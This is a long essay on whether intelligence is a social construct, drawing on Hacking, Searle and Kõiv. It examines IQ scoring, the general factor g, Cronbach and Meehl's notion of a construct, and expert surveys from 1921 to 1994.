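# Is Intelligence a Social Construct?

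## The claim and the terms it uses

Intelligence is the everyday and scientific idea of mental ability, the thing people have in mind when they call one child quick and another slow to learn. Psychologists have tested for it for more than a century, and schools, armies and immigration officials have sorted people by the results. In all that time psychologists have not settled on one definition of it. Some people conclude that intelligence is a social construct, something that owes its existence or its character to social practices. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

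1. Psychologists have no single agreed definition of intelligence.
2. Whatever has no agreed definition is a social construct.
3. So intelligence is a social construct.

The argument's form is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines, and means the same thing by "social construct" throughout, has to accept the third.

Line 1 has considerable support. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes one definition of intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Another defines it as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response, rethink it in imagination and then act on the revised version. A third lists seven marks of intelligent activity, including difficulty, economy and social value. It is not obvious that these describe the same thing. The philosopher Davide Serpico notes in an encyclopedia entry, *Intelligence*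 (2025), that surveys of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have found dozens of definitions, though abstract reasoning and the ability to learn recur in them.

### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

The label, or something close to it, is easy to find in print, but the complete three-line argument is harder to find because the writers who come closest to its conclusion mostly use different arguments.

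In *Re-envisioning Intelligence in Cultural Context*, a chapter of *Intelligence in Context*, edited by Robert Sternberg and David Preiss, Suzuki, Caso and Yucel (2022) argue that intelligence is "a cultural creation" that has disadvantaged Black and Indigenous people and other people of color. They argue that psychologists built the values of white, Western, middle-class society into their definitions and tests. They open by quoting the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who complained in 1927 that the word had so many meanings that in the end it had none, but their objection would apply even to a definition that every psychologist accepted. They raise it against one that 52 scholars endorsed in the 1990s, arguing that it favors speed and advance planning, which mainstream American culture prizes.

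Suzuki, Caso and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Contextualizing Positionality, Intersectionality, and Intelligence in the Anthropocene*. They quote an American Psychological Association task force, which found that no concept of intelligence "commands universal assent". Their own objection is again that the prevailing concepts leave out the skills of people whom Western psychologists seldom consulted.

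Textbook authors tend to appeal to differences between cultures. Stangor, Walinga and Sanders write in *The Social, Cultural, and Political Aspects of Intelligence* that "intelligence is defined by the culture in which it exists." According to Macmillan's *Intelligence*, a chapter for beginning students, people call whatever qualities bring success in their own time and place intelligence, such as knowing the medicinal plants of Cameroon's equatorial forest or mastering a difficult course in a North American high school. The same chapter also says that the ability to learn from experience, solve problems and adapt is common to both places. CUNY's *Intelligence*, another introductory chapter, moves straight from a list of cultural differences to the remark that even Western psychologists disagree on a definition. That comes close to treating the two as one phenomenon, but cultures may prize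 different abilities even if the psychologists within each culture agree with one another.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (1993) argues in *The Invention of Intelligence* that tests led people to think of intelligence as a single ability. He asks readers to imagine a New Intelligence Test with nine parts, including recalling names, making small talk, playing golf or tennis, and family income, which are combined into one score. If universities and law firms selected people by this score, applicants would train for every part and schools would change what they taught. Before long, people would think of the nine things as a single ability, give it a name (Hanson proposes "NITwit") and worry about how much of it they had. Hanson gives psychologists' debates over the definition of intelligence only half a sentence, and his argument doesn't depend on them. It would be weaker, though, if the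 abilities on real tests were already correlated before anyone trained for a test, and a thought experiment can't provide the evidence needed to settle that.

Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell University, holds a more mixed position. In a 2015 lecture, according to Fordham University's summary, he said that psychology had taken an invented concept and treated it as a discovery. Yet in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) writes that "there certainly is a real phenomenon to be explained," though he notes that some definitions of intelligence contradict one another. He also thinks almost all the definitions agree that intelligence involves adapting to one's environment.

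Other writers do argue from the lack of a definition, but they reach different conclusions. Capital as Power's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2021) compares intelligence with mass. Newton defined mass as force divided by acceleration, *m* = *F*/*a*, and precise measurement followed from that precise definition. Psychologists have no comparable definition of intelligence, and the essay concludes that general intelligence does not exist. This is a separate claim from the one in line 3, because a social construct can exist, as money does. BBC Science Focus's *'It's rigged'* (2026) gives the failure to agree on a definition as one reason for giving up IQ scores, which is a conclusion about a kind of test.

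*Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that ethical values help determine which abilities count as intelligence, and that this is why experts disagree about it. If so, their disagreement has a social cause. But disagreement can also have other causes, such as ignorance of how the mind works, and anyone who cites it as evidence for the role of values would have to rule those out.

### Tests, scores and the general factor

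Most of these authors are talking about intelligence tests at least part of the time. Test-takers work through a series of short tasks, which usually have one right answer and are often timed. Hanson lists doing mathematical problems, comparing shapes, sorting objects or ideas into classes, defining words and remembering historical events. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery, gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Raven's Progressive Matrices uses no words. The test-taker sees a grid of patterns with one piece missing and picks the piece that completes it. Some test items depend on local knowledge. Suzuki and colleagues (2024) point to Wechsler questions about historical figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. The tests also leave out many things people do well or badly, such as athletics.

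An IQ score compares a person's performance with that of others of the same age. Test makers convert the raw results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. Suppose people of a given age answer 50 items correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who answers 60 correctly is one standard deviation above the mean and gets an IQ of 115. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 95 percent between 70 and 130. IQ has no unit comparable to centimeters for height. A person with an IQ of 120 is not a fifth more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, and if everyone of a certain age improved by the same amount, the average would still be 100 after test makers rescaled the test.

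People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most people to be good at arithmetic and pattern puzzles, though there are many exceptions. The scoring does not guarantee this result. Time spent on words might have come at the expense of numbers, making good readers poor at arithmetic. Serpico reports that the finding is not disputed even by psychologists who have proposed rival theories because they think the tests miss much of what matters.

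Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, lay behind the correlations among scores on different mental tests. In its modest sense, *g* is a statistical factor that summarizes what those scores have in common. It accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variance in the scores, and narrower abilities, the peculiarities of each test and chance account for the rest. An IQ is one person's score on one test, whereas researchers extract *g* from the correlations among many tests taken by many people. Serpico says that *g* is relatively uncontroversial as a summary of those correlations. Disputes arise when people identify it with a single ability or a single process in the brain.

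*g* is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and infer from patterns in what they can observe. Doctors make the same kind of inference when they judge the severity of a patient's depression from answers about sleep, appetite and mood. The inference alone doesn't show whether *g* causes the test scores or is just a convenient summary of them, as a price index summarizes the prices of bread and rent without causing them.

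### "Construct" and "social construct"

Psychologists call the attributes they posit in this way "constructs", a term that invites confusion. The usage goes back to a 1955 article by the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". They were addressing the practical problem of how to check a test when there is no single outcome that everyone accepts as the standard. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but tests of anxiety or intelligence have no such standard.

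They answered by treating the attribute as part of a theory. A construct, in their sense, is an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. Researchers spell out how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to behavior, then check whether the scores fit. If a test measures children's intelligence, for instance, older children should answer more items correctly than younger ones, and the scores should correlate with scores on similar tests and with success in school. BBC Science Focus says IQ explains about 30 per cent of the variability in school grades and counts this against the tests, though a psychologist could as easily count it in their favor. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the test or with the theory. A test's construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading its scores as a measure of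 the attribute.

In this sense, "construct" describes an idea's standing within a science and doesn't imply that society made the thing the idea is about. Psychologists still use the word this way. *Developing a strategic guideline to design an intelligence instrument* (2026), a paper on tests for South African schoolchildren, recommends defining the construct first and then establishing that the instrument measures it. It is normal for a construct to lack an agreed definition. A passage in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* (2022) begins, "Like most constructs in the social sciences, there are many definitions of intelligence," and Cronbach and Meehl devised their method for attributes that no single criterion can define to everyone's satisfaction.

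The term "social construct" comes from discussions about what kinds of things exist. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) summarizes how philosophers of the social world distinguish social constructs, which exist because humans construct them, from natural kinds, which exist regardless of how human minds interpret them. Its example of a social construct is friendship, because calling someone a close friend can help make them one. Philosophers also distinguish cases where social practices cause a thing from cases where they are part of what it is to be that thing.

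The two phrases are easy to confuse. When a psychologist calls intelligence a construct, a listener may take this as an admission that people made it up. Fordham University's summary of Sternberg's lecture calls intelligence an "invented concept" in one sentence and a "construct" that makes sense in Western-style schools in the next, and a reader could take "construct" in either sense.

Working memory capacity, the amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at the same time, shows why this step is a bad one. Researchers don't observe it directly but infer it from tasks such as remembering a string of letters while checking sums, so it is a construct by Cronbach and Meehl's standard. Its nature is also disputed. Serpico reports that some researchers attribute its connection with reasoning to resistance to interference rather than to memory as such, and that others deny it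 is a single process. The Wechsler test gives a score for it alongside the others. Yet people do not ordinarily call working memory capacity a social construct, and the word "construct" is no reason to do so.

A defender of the label may reply that intelligence is a special case because "intelligent" is a word of praise, different cultures apply it to different skills, and school places and jobs can depend on test scores. This is a fair reply, but it rests on those facts and not on psychologists' use of the word "construct". Pointing out that someone has mixed up the two senses of "construct" also doesn't prove that intelligence is *not* a social construct, because one thing can be a construct in both senses. Social class is a theoretical attribute that researchers estimate from income, schooling and occupation, and it is also a product of social arrangements, if anything is.

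Does disagreement over the definition of intelligence support the label? And if the label is correct, for that reason or another, what would it add to a definition? Someone who accepted line 3 would still need to know which abilities to count as intelligence and what a test of it should contain.

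## What "social construct" can mean when said of intelligence

Many people accept that gender is socially constructed, but Haslanger (2017), in *The Sex/Gender Distinction and the Social Construction of Reality*, calls the meaning of that claim "controversial and often unclear". The claim is no clearer when made about intelligence. Someone who calls intelligence a social construct may be talking about the word, a test, a difference between two children, or something in a child's mind. They may mean that society caused it or that society is part of what it is. Evidence for one of these claims can give no support to another.

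### Hacking's analysis

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking listed book titles on the social construction of things from authorship to Zulu nationalism. He advised readers to ask what the point of using the phrase "social construction" was, rather than begin by defining it. He believed the point was usually to make people look again at something they had accepted without much thought.

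He set the typical claim out in parts. Let X be whatever someone says is a social construct. There is a precondition:

- People take X for granted, and X seems inevitable.

Against that background a constructionist asserts the first of these theses, and often the other two as well:

- X need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Social events and forces that could have gone differently produced or shaped it.
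- X is quite bad as it is.
- People would be much better off if they got rid of X or changed it radically.

The precondition explains why anyone bothers to make the claim. A book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve would be silly, because everyone knows that people set up the Federal Reserve. The idea of "the economy" is another matter. Forty years before Hacking wrote, it was hard to find on the front pages of newspapers, and now people can hardly think about industrial life without it, so a book on its construction might tell readers something. (Intelligence may or may not meet the precondition, depending on who is listening.)

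If something was not inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is bad or should be abolished. The metric system, for example, need not have existed, but few people who use it want to be rid of it. Someone who thinks the idea of intelligence does harm has to show this separately.

Hacking also graded constructionists by how far they go. If X is IQ testing, a historical constructionist describes how social events produced it and may have no view on whether it is good. An ironic one adds that we are stuck with it for now because it has become part of how we think. A reformist considers it bad and wants to improve what can be improved, perhaps by replacing questions that favor some groups. An unmasking constructionist tries to strip it of authority by exposing the purposes it serves. Hacking put reform and unmasking at the same level because a person can do either without the other. A rebellious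 constructionist holds all three theses, and a revolutionary tries to abolish the tests. Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that psychologists built the values of white middle-class society into their tests, are close to unmasking, while the BBC Science Focus case for giving up IQ scores is rebellious.

Hacking took the notion of unmasking from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who described it as undermining an idea without trying to refute it. An idea can serve powerful people and still be accurate. If officials used test scores to keep certain people out of a country or a school, that is evidence that the testing did harm, but it leaves open whether the scores measured anything.

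Hacking's main distinction is between objects and ideas. By objects he meant, loosely, whatever is in the world: children, rent, throwing a ball, genes, quarks. Ideas are concepts, theories and ways of classifying things, which people can discuss and reject in public. (He kept words like "fact", "truth" and "reality" apart from both. He called them elevator words, because they raise the level of the discussion, and he noted that dictionaries tend to define them in a circle.)

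Hacking's example of why the distinction matters is a 1992 book by Moussa on the social construction of women refugees. Moussa's subject was the classification "woman refugee" as Canada used it, not the obvious fact that social events turn women into refugees. Legislators, social workers, lawyers, activists, immigrant groups and the women themselves had made the woman refugee a recognized kind of person. The classification was embedded in what Hacking calls its matrix, which included court decisions, passports, airport counters, detention centers and a great deal of paperwork. Under different laws, Canada might have classified the same women differently, but they would still have fled.

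The classification then affects the women themselves. Canada may deport a woman whom officials do not classify as a refugee, so she learns which characteristics she must establish and how to live so that she has them. She may come to see her own experience in those terms. "Women refugees are socially constructed" could therefore mean that persecution drove these women from home, which nobody doubts. It could mean that lawyers and officials shaped the category, which a historian of Canadian immigration could check in the archives. Or it could mean that the category changed the women, which someone would have to study the women to find out.

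"Gifted child" allows the same three readings. Suppose a school district starts a program for gifted children, and a committee creates the category by setting the entry mark at an IQ of 130. Some children in the district could already reason faster than others before the committee met, perhaps because of how their parents had brought them up. Being admitted to the program may also change the children. A critic who shows that the committee chose 130 arbitrarily has identified a flaw in the category but has not yet shown anything about the children's reasoning.

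### Causing a thing and being part of what it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008, revised 2024) distinguishes two ways social activity can construct a thing. Social activity *causally* constructs a thing if it causes the thing to exist or persist, or controls the properties typical of its kind. It *constitutively* constructs a thing if nothing could be of that kind without that activity.

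Money is the standard constitutive case. A chemist could not discover that a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars by analyzing its paper and ink. It is money because people treat such pieces of paper as money, and it would stop being money without that institution, even if the paper stayed the same. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, calls such facts institutional and contrasts them with brute facts, such as the snow near the summit of Everest, which need no institution. Institutional facts don't require a formal agreement. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, considers a toy theory in which a whole community creates property by unanimous agreement, but rejects it, partly because no such agreement ever took place.

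*Causal Social Construction* (Kõiv 2019) illustrates the causal relation with the footballer David Beckham's tattoos. Social expectations and the available technology caused him to have many of them, but having ink in one's skin doesn't consist in standing in a relation to any institution, as being a president does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a watch. Watches exist because people had the idea of a watch and built some. Something with the same inner workings could still have always been lying on a heath, though this is absurdly unlikely, whereas a dollar bill could not, whatever it looked like.

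A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare defines a thing as causally constructed when social factors play a significant role in causing it to have the features that make it count as one of its kind. By this definition, a girl is causally constructed as intelligent if schooling plays a significant role in giving her the skills for which people call her intelligent. The word "significant" makes the definition hard to limit. Kõiv points out that a modern adult with 32 teeth would have starved without industrially produced food, and so would not have those teeth. By that reasoning, teeth and almost everything else about modern people are social constructs.

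Kõiv's remedy is to make every such claim a comparison. A fact is causally constructed if some specified alternative to the actual social conditions meets three requirements:

1. Under the alternative conditions, the fact would not hold.
2. The alternative exists in some society, past or present, or people could in practice bring it about.
3. The alternative satisfies whatever other limits the context sets, such as being morally acceptable.

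The 32 teeth fail the second requirement because the alternative that would remove everyone's teeth is something like an asteroid ending human life, and no society lives under those conditions. The fact that most adults in Italy speak a language fails it too. They would not speak one if nobody had ever talked to them, but people talk in every society.

The third requirement is the weakest. Kõiv adds it because of cases like foot-binding. Women's feet in Western countries would be smaller if parents bound them, as many did in northern China in the nineteenth century, but it seems strange to call their present size a social construct. Yet whether an alternative is wicked has no obvious bearing on whether a trait has social causes. Severe neglect in childhood can damage a person's ability to reason, and it is still a social cause even though it is immoral. The requirement makes more sense as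 a rule about which social causes deserve a constructionist's attention, since most constructionists hope to change something.

The comparison also shows why genetic causes need not rule out social ones. Kõiv imagines a woman named Roberta who does most of the child care in her family. She might not do so if she had a different genome, or if she had the same genome but lived under different parenting norms. Even if a study showed that she would do most of the child care under Italian, Greek, Russian or German norms, she might not under Danish ones. The genetic finding conflicts with the constructionist's claim only if the environments studied include the one the constructionist has in mind. So if researchers found that genes explained much of the variation in IQ among children at broadly similar schools, they would learn little about the effects of very different schools.

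### Four things that might be constructed

Applied to intelligence, these distinctions give eight claims. In Hacking's terms, the concept of intelligence is an idea, while the test, the differences between people and the ability itself are objects.

| What is constructed, and how | The claim | What would make it true | Evidence that bears on it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, causally | Social events gave people the concept of intelligence they have | With a different history, they would have a different concept or none | Histories of the word and its uses; concepts in other cultures | Trivial in outline, substantive in detail |
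| The concept, constitutively | A shared concept consists partly in people's sharing it | No public concept can exist without people who use it | Reflection on what concepts are | Trivial |
| The test and its scale, causally | People devised the tests and chose what went into them | Test makers wrote the items and the scoring rules | Test manuals and archives | Trivial |
| The test and its scale, constitutively | Having an IQ of 115 is having a place on a scale that people adopted | Nobody could have an IQ without the scoring conventions | The scoring rules | Trivial |
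| Differences between people, causally | Social conditions make some people abler than others | Under other real or feasible conditions, the gaps would shrink, grow or reverse | Studies of schooling, adoption and social change | Substantive |
| Differences between people, constitutively | Being abler than someone consists partly in how society ranks the two | The gap would vanish if nobody ranked them, though both performed as before | What people mean by "abler"; abilities that nobody has noticed | Contested |
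| The ability itself, causally | Social practices produce the ability or give it its form | Without those practices, people would lack it, or it would come apart into unrelated skills | Performance, and correlations between tests, in people with different upbringings | Substantive |
| The ability itself, constitutively | Being intelligent consists partly in being good at what one's society values | People could become less intelligent by moving abroad, with no change in what they can do | How people use the word; what the skills have in common besides approval | Contested |

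Every concept that people learn from one another has social causes, including the concept of an electron. If calling the concept of intelligence a social construct means only this, it is true and not worth arguing over. The more disputable claim is that people could have divided up mental abilities differently with equal success, and that institutions explain why they didn't. Hacking describes a similar dispute about quarks. In *Constructing Quarks*, Andrew Pickering argues that physics could have developed differently and succeeded just as well, while most physicists think it was bound to arrive at the quark. For intelligence, the question is whether people with other purposes, looking at the same abilities, would have arrived at much the same concept. A single history can't answer this because it shows only the concept that people did develop, so comparisons between cultures are better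 evidence.

The constitutive claim about the concept of intelligence is true of any concept, because concepts need people to think them. This includes concepts of things that would exist without people, such as volcanoes.

**The test and its scale.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "overt constructions" for things that everyone knows to be social, such as being a United States senator or a licensed dog. An IQ score is one of them. Epstein separates what sets up a social kind from what it takes to belong to it. For example, in some societies an animal caught on someone else's land belongs to whoever caught it, and in others it belongs to the landowner. How either rule came to be in force is a separate question from who owns a particular rabbit under it. With IQ, test makers' decisions set up the scale, and a person's place on it depends on how their answers compare with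 those of other people of the same age.

The conventional parts of an IQ score are the mean of 100, the age bands and above all the choice of tasks. Comparison with other people doesn't make the score conventional, since a hermit can be taller than average without anyone having measured him. A psychologist who designs tests can agree that IQ is a social construct in this sense and still hold that it measures something real. People also chose the zero point of the Celsius scale, but heat doesn't depend on that choice. The analogy shows only that a conventional scale can measure something real, not that IQ does.

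The claim that social conditions cause differences in intelligence between people could turn out false, and researchers can test it. They have to keep it separate from claims about the average. Suppose two children answer 40 and 60 questions correctly, and better teaching then adds ten to each score. The gap is still 20. Suppose instead that only the weaker child had been badly taught, and good teaching raises her score to 55. The gap is now five, so most of the original gap had a social cause. Evidence that whole populations have improved is therefore not in itself evidence about why one person does better than another.

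People's ideas may be among the causes. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout calls something discursively constructed if it is the way it is, to a significant extent, because of what people attribute to it or how they classify it. A teacher who believes a boy is slow may give him easier work, and he may fall behind in reading as a result. This is still causal construction, because the boy really does read less well. If such changes in pupils then alter what "slow" describes, Hacking calls this a looping effect.

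The constitutive claim is right about some differences. To be in the gifted program is simply to have been admitted to it by the school. The claim is much less plausible for differences in performance. If one islander can repeat eight digits from memory and her neighbor can repeat five, that difference exists whether or not anyone on the island ranks them. A constructionist might answer that remembering more digits only counts as being more able because somebody values it. That may be true, but it concerns which abilities make up intelligence, not whether people differ in them.

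**The ability itself.** By Kõiv's test, a bare capacity to learn and reason is probably not a causal construct, for the same reason that speaking a language is not. Children need other people to develop it, but every society provides them. It is less clear whether society causes intelligence to appear to be a single ability. Hanson imagined a test that led people to regard golf, small talk and remembering names as one ability, and led applicants to train for all of them together. If schools have done something similar with vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then the apparent unity of intelligence has a social cause. Finding out would require comparing people whose schooling differed.

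The most disputed of the eight claims is that social relations are part of what intelligence is. Stangor and colleagues write that the culture defines intelligence, which amounts to this claim if they mean it literally. One version, that being intelligent is partly a matter of being thought intelligent, is easy to reject because people speak without contradiction of a pupil whose intelligence every teacher missed. Searle makes the equivalent claim about cocktail parties, that part of being one is being thought to be one.

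A better version appeals to what people value, and could be modelled on Searle's account of biological functions. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but according to Searle, calling this the heart's *function* adds a value, namely survival. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, a noisier heart would be a better one. Similarly, a brain stores words and compares shapes regardless of anyone's opinion, but counting these abilities as intelligence, and not counting tennis, might reflect a choice of values. Searle concedes that many biologists and philosophers disagree with him about functions. Larry Wright's rival account doesn't depend on anyone's values. It holds that pumping is the heart's function because hearts pump and are there because they do.

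Even if Searle is right, this version awkwardly implies that people can become less intelligent without forgetting anything. If intelligence consists partly in being good at what the surrounding society values, someone who knows every medicinal plant in a Cameroonian forest becomes less intelligent when she flies to Toronto, where few people care about such knowledge. A defender could accept this and say that people can also become poor overnight when their currency stops being legal tender. An opponent would say that people in the two places use the same word for different skills, as people in different countries use "football" for different games, and that she is as good at each of those skills after the move as before.

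Asking people what they mean by "intelligence" may not settle whether it is a social construct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim that a seemingly natural thing is secretly social can't rest on the meaning of the word, because ordinary speakers think they are talking about something natural. Constructionists can reply with an argument from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that people can refer to a thing while being badly mistaken about what it is. People referred to water long before they knew that it was H₂O, so they might also refer to a social kind without knowing that it is social. The dispute then depends on what investigation finds. Constructionists have a case if the skills that people call intelligent have nothing in common except that a society rewards them, but a much weaker one if those skills depend on a shared mental process.

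### Constructed and real

Something can be socially constructed in the causal sense and still be real. Haslanger (2015) mentions cockapoos, dogs that exist because people bred them and that shed very little because people bred them for hair instead of fur.

Constitutive construction is more puzzling, because a thing that exists only through people's attitudes seems to be under their control. Searle resolves this by distinguishing two senses of "objective". Mountains are objective in the first sense because they exist whether or not anyone has a mind, which is not true of pains or money. The second sense applies to judgments. The judgment that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is objective because its truth is a matter of fact, while the judgment that he was a better artist than Rubens is not, because it depends partly on the attitudes of whoever is judging.

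Either of the two senses can apply without the other. Everest exists independently of minds, but "Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is a matter of taste. A pain exists only because someone feels it, yet it can be a plain fact that a man has a pain in his lower back. Searle's screwdriver has a mass and a chemical composition that don't depend on anyone. It is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one, but anyone who called it a spoon would still be wrong.

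Like a screwdriver, an IQ of 115 depends on minds for its existence, yet whether a given woman has one is an objective matter. There would be no such score without scoring conventions, but anyone can check hers by rescoring her answers against the published norms. Whether she is more intelligent than a man who scored 105 is a further question. If calling a person intelligent partly expresses esteem, the answer may be more like a judgment about whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. So we can't conclude that the test measures intelligence because its scores are objective, or that it measures nothing because they depend on conventions.

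The fact that a thing can be both socially constructed and real doesn't show that intelligence, or any other particular thing, is both. In 1996 the literary scholar Stanley Fish argued in the *New York Times* that balls and strikes in baseball are both, and that physicists therefore had no reason to be upset when sociologists called quarks socially constructed. Hacking objects that there would be no strikes without the rules of baseball, whereas quarks, if there are any, don't depend on human rules.

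Hacking admits that he once mistakenly wrote of child abuse both that "it is a real evil" and that it was constructed. The behavior was the evil, and people had constructed the concept, so "it" referred to two different things. "Intelligence is real, but it is a social construct" can contain the same mistake. If the speaker means that the ability is real and the concept has a history, few psychologists would disagree.

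### Gergen's objection

Some constructionists would refuse to fill in the table. In *Social Construction* (2009), an entry in The Corsini Encyclopedia of Psychology, the psychologist Kenneth Gergen argues that nobody can make a significant observation without a perspective that orients it. In that sense, he writes, research has no findings and "there are only makings". He lists cognition among the "putative realities" whose construction researchers have explored. On this view, psychologists can't separate the concept of intelligence from the ability, because they can't set their concepts aside and inspect the ability on its own. Gergen therefore recommends judging a theory by its effects on society: which institutions it supports, whom it favors and whom it pushes to the margins.

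He is right that nobody can study intelligence without some concept of it, and that the concept influences what the researcher counts. A psychologist who takes intelligence to be fast, abstract reasoning will not write questions about medicinal plants. But it doesn't follow that the concept and the ability are the same thing. Searle observes that people need language to state that there is snow on Everest, but that the fact is distinct from the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Ptolemy, who helped to construct a geocentric theory of the universe in the second century but did not construct a geocentric universe.

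If Gergen's argument works, it applies equally to teeth, quarks and rainfall, and we would learn nothing about intelligence in particular from calling it a social construct. Philosophers often object that views this general must apply to themselves and so start a regress. Gergen anticipates this objection and says that constructionism, like every other approach to knowledge, belongs to a culture and a history. He offers it as useful, without claiming that it holds for all times and places.

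That reply avoids a contradiction, but it makes Gergen's own standard hard to apply. To say that a theory of intelligence favors some people and marginalizes others is to report a finding about them. If there are no findings, no one can have found that the tests did harm, and critics of testing lose as much as testers do. In practice Gergen doesn't go that far. He thinks psychologists can use measurement and statistics to study homelessness, or to find out whether a job-training program works, while remembering that the terms of such studies come from a culture. But a researcher who counts homeless people has to distinguish the definition of homelessness from the number of people sleeping outside, because a change in the definition can halve the count without housing anyone. A researcher who studies whether a new curriculum helps children reason has to make the same kind of distinction, or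 higher scores on an easier test would be mistaken for better reasoning.

Gergen could point out that people, unlike rocks, can be influenced by the ideas others have about them. Hacking agrees, and thinks social construction is often interesting because classifications and the people classified affect each other. But a researcher who wants to show that a label changed a child has to describe the child separately from the label, and find out what the child could do before anyone applied it.

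## What surveys of experts show about the disagreement

Psychologists have no single agreed definition of intelligence, but two people can word a definition differently and still agree about nearly every case. Researchers have been asking experts what they mean by intelligence since 1921, and the answers give a better idea of how much the experts agree and what they disagree about.

### Two symposia, 65 years apart

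In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they took intelligence to be, how group tests could best measure it and what research should come next. It published their answers as a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, which had 14 contributors according to a reference article by EBSCO. Colvin, at Brown University, defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn". Pintner, at Ohio State, defined it as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations. Lewis Terman, at Stanford, defined it as abstract thinking, including the use of language and other symbols, according to EBSCO. Thorndike, at Columbia, called intellect "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Thurstone, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, defined intelligence as the ability to hold back an instinctive response and rework it in imagination.

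The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing* describes the 1921 definitions as largely supplementing one another, with each writer emphasizing a different aspect of the same behavior. Thorndike guessed that psychologists would agree in about 90 percent of cases if they sorted human behavior by whether it mainly involved intellect, character, skill or temperament, but would seldom agree if they tried to make the boundaries exact. For example, he pointed out that a great scholar's achievement may be partly due to eye muscles that make reading a pastime. A collection of definitions does not distinguish agreement about clear cases from agreement about boundaries, as Thorndike did.

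In 1986 Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked 24 experts what intelligence is and published their replies as *What Is Intelligence?* Sternberg and Cynthia Berg then counted how often contributors to this symposium and an earlier one from 1921 had mentioned each attribute. The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.50, so attributes that were popular in 1921 tended to be popular in 1986, but with plenty of exceptions. Roughly half the contributors in each year named higher-level thinking, such as reasoning and problem solving. Sternberg and Kaufman report in *Human abilities* that the 1921 contributors emphasized learning and adaptation, which remained important in 1986. The later group paid more attention to metacognition, people's knowledge and control of their own thinking, and some of them included whatever a culture values as part of intelligence.

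Both symposia were small, and the organizers chose whom to invite. The correlation also depends on how the coders grouped the answers, since they had to decide whether "learns" and "adjusts to new conditions" were one attribute or two. It compares one year's answers with another's, so it doesn't measure how closely the experts in 1986 agreed with each other.

### The 1984 questionnaire

Open-ended questions can make experts seem further apart than they are. An expert who defines intelligence as "the capacity to learn" may also consider reasoning part of it but not have thought to mention it. Snyderman and Rothman (1987), in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same list.

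In September 1984, Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman mailed a 48-question booklet to 1,020 people drawn at random from the membership lists of American scholarly organizations. They took more names from groups whose members were likely to know about many aspects of testing, such as educational and school psychologists, than from groups with a narrower interest, such as sociologists of education and cognitive scientists. They received 661 completed questionnaires, or 65 percent. They also telephoned 40 of the 266 people who had returned nothing. Most said they were too busy or didn't feel qualified, and only six objected to the questionnaire itself.

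One question asked respondents to check which of 13 descriptions were important elements of intelligence. The results fell into three groups:

- Nearly everyone checked abstract thinking or reasoning (99.3 percent), problem-solving ability (97.7) and the capacity to acquire knowledge (96).
- A majority checked memory (80.5), adaptation to one's environment (77.2), mental speed (71.7), linguistic competence (71), mathematical competence (67.9), general knowledge (62.4) and creativity (59.6).
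- Fewer than a quarter checked sensory acuity (24.4), goal-directedness (24) and achievement motivation (18.9).

The shares of respondents who left out each of the three most popular items add up to only 7 percent, so at least 93 percent must have checked all three. Two respondents picked at random would have differed, on average, on about four of the 13 items. They would have differed on creativity almost half the time and on abstract thinking less than 2 percent of the time.

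The same people were much less sure that they agreed. Fifty-three percent said psychologists and educators had a consensus on what kinds of behavior are called intelligent, and 39.5 percent said they did not. Those who said no may have been thinking about the disputed items, theory, or wording, but they weren't asked for their reasons.

The survey's results have other limits. "Expert" was a loose category, because a third of the respondents had never written an article or chapter on intelligence or testing, and the median respondent had written three. Calling something an important element of intelligence also falls short of defining intelligence, because it leaves open how the elements fit together. The list had no entry for social skill. Respondents could write in their own items, but no single addition came from more than 2 percent of them. This suggests that few thought social skill was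 central, though people filling in a long form don't often add to it.

### Statements that groups of experts signed

In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement by the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She wrote it in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book, which had caused an uproar that year, mainly over race. In the statement she defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Suzuki and colleagues object that this definition favors speed and advance planning.

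Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers. Fifty-two signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. By her account, seven of those who refused thought it did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons. Those who refused included Cronbach, Sternberg and Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association. Campbell counted only ten measurement experts among the signers.

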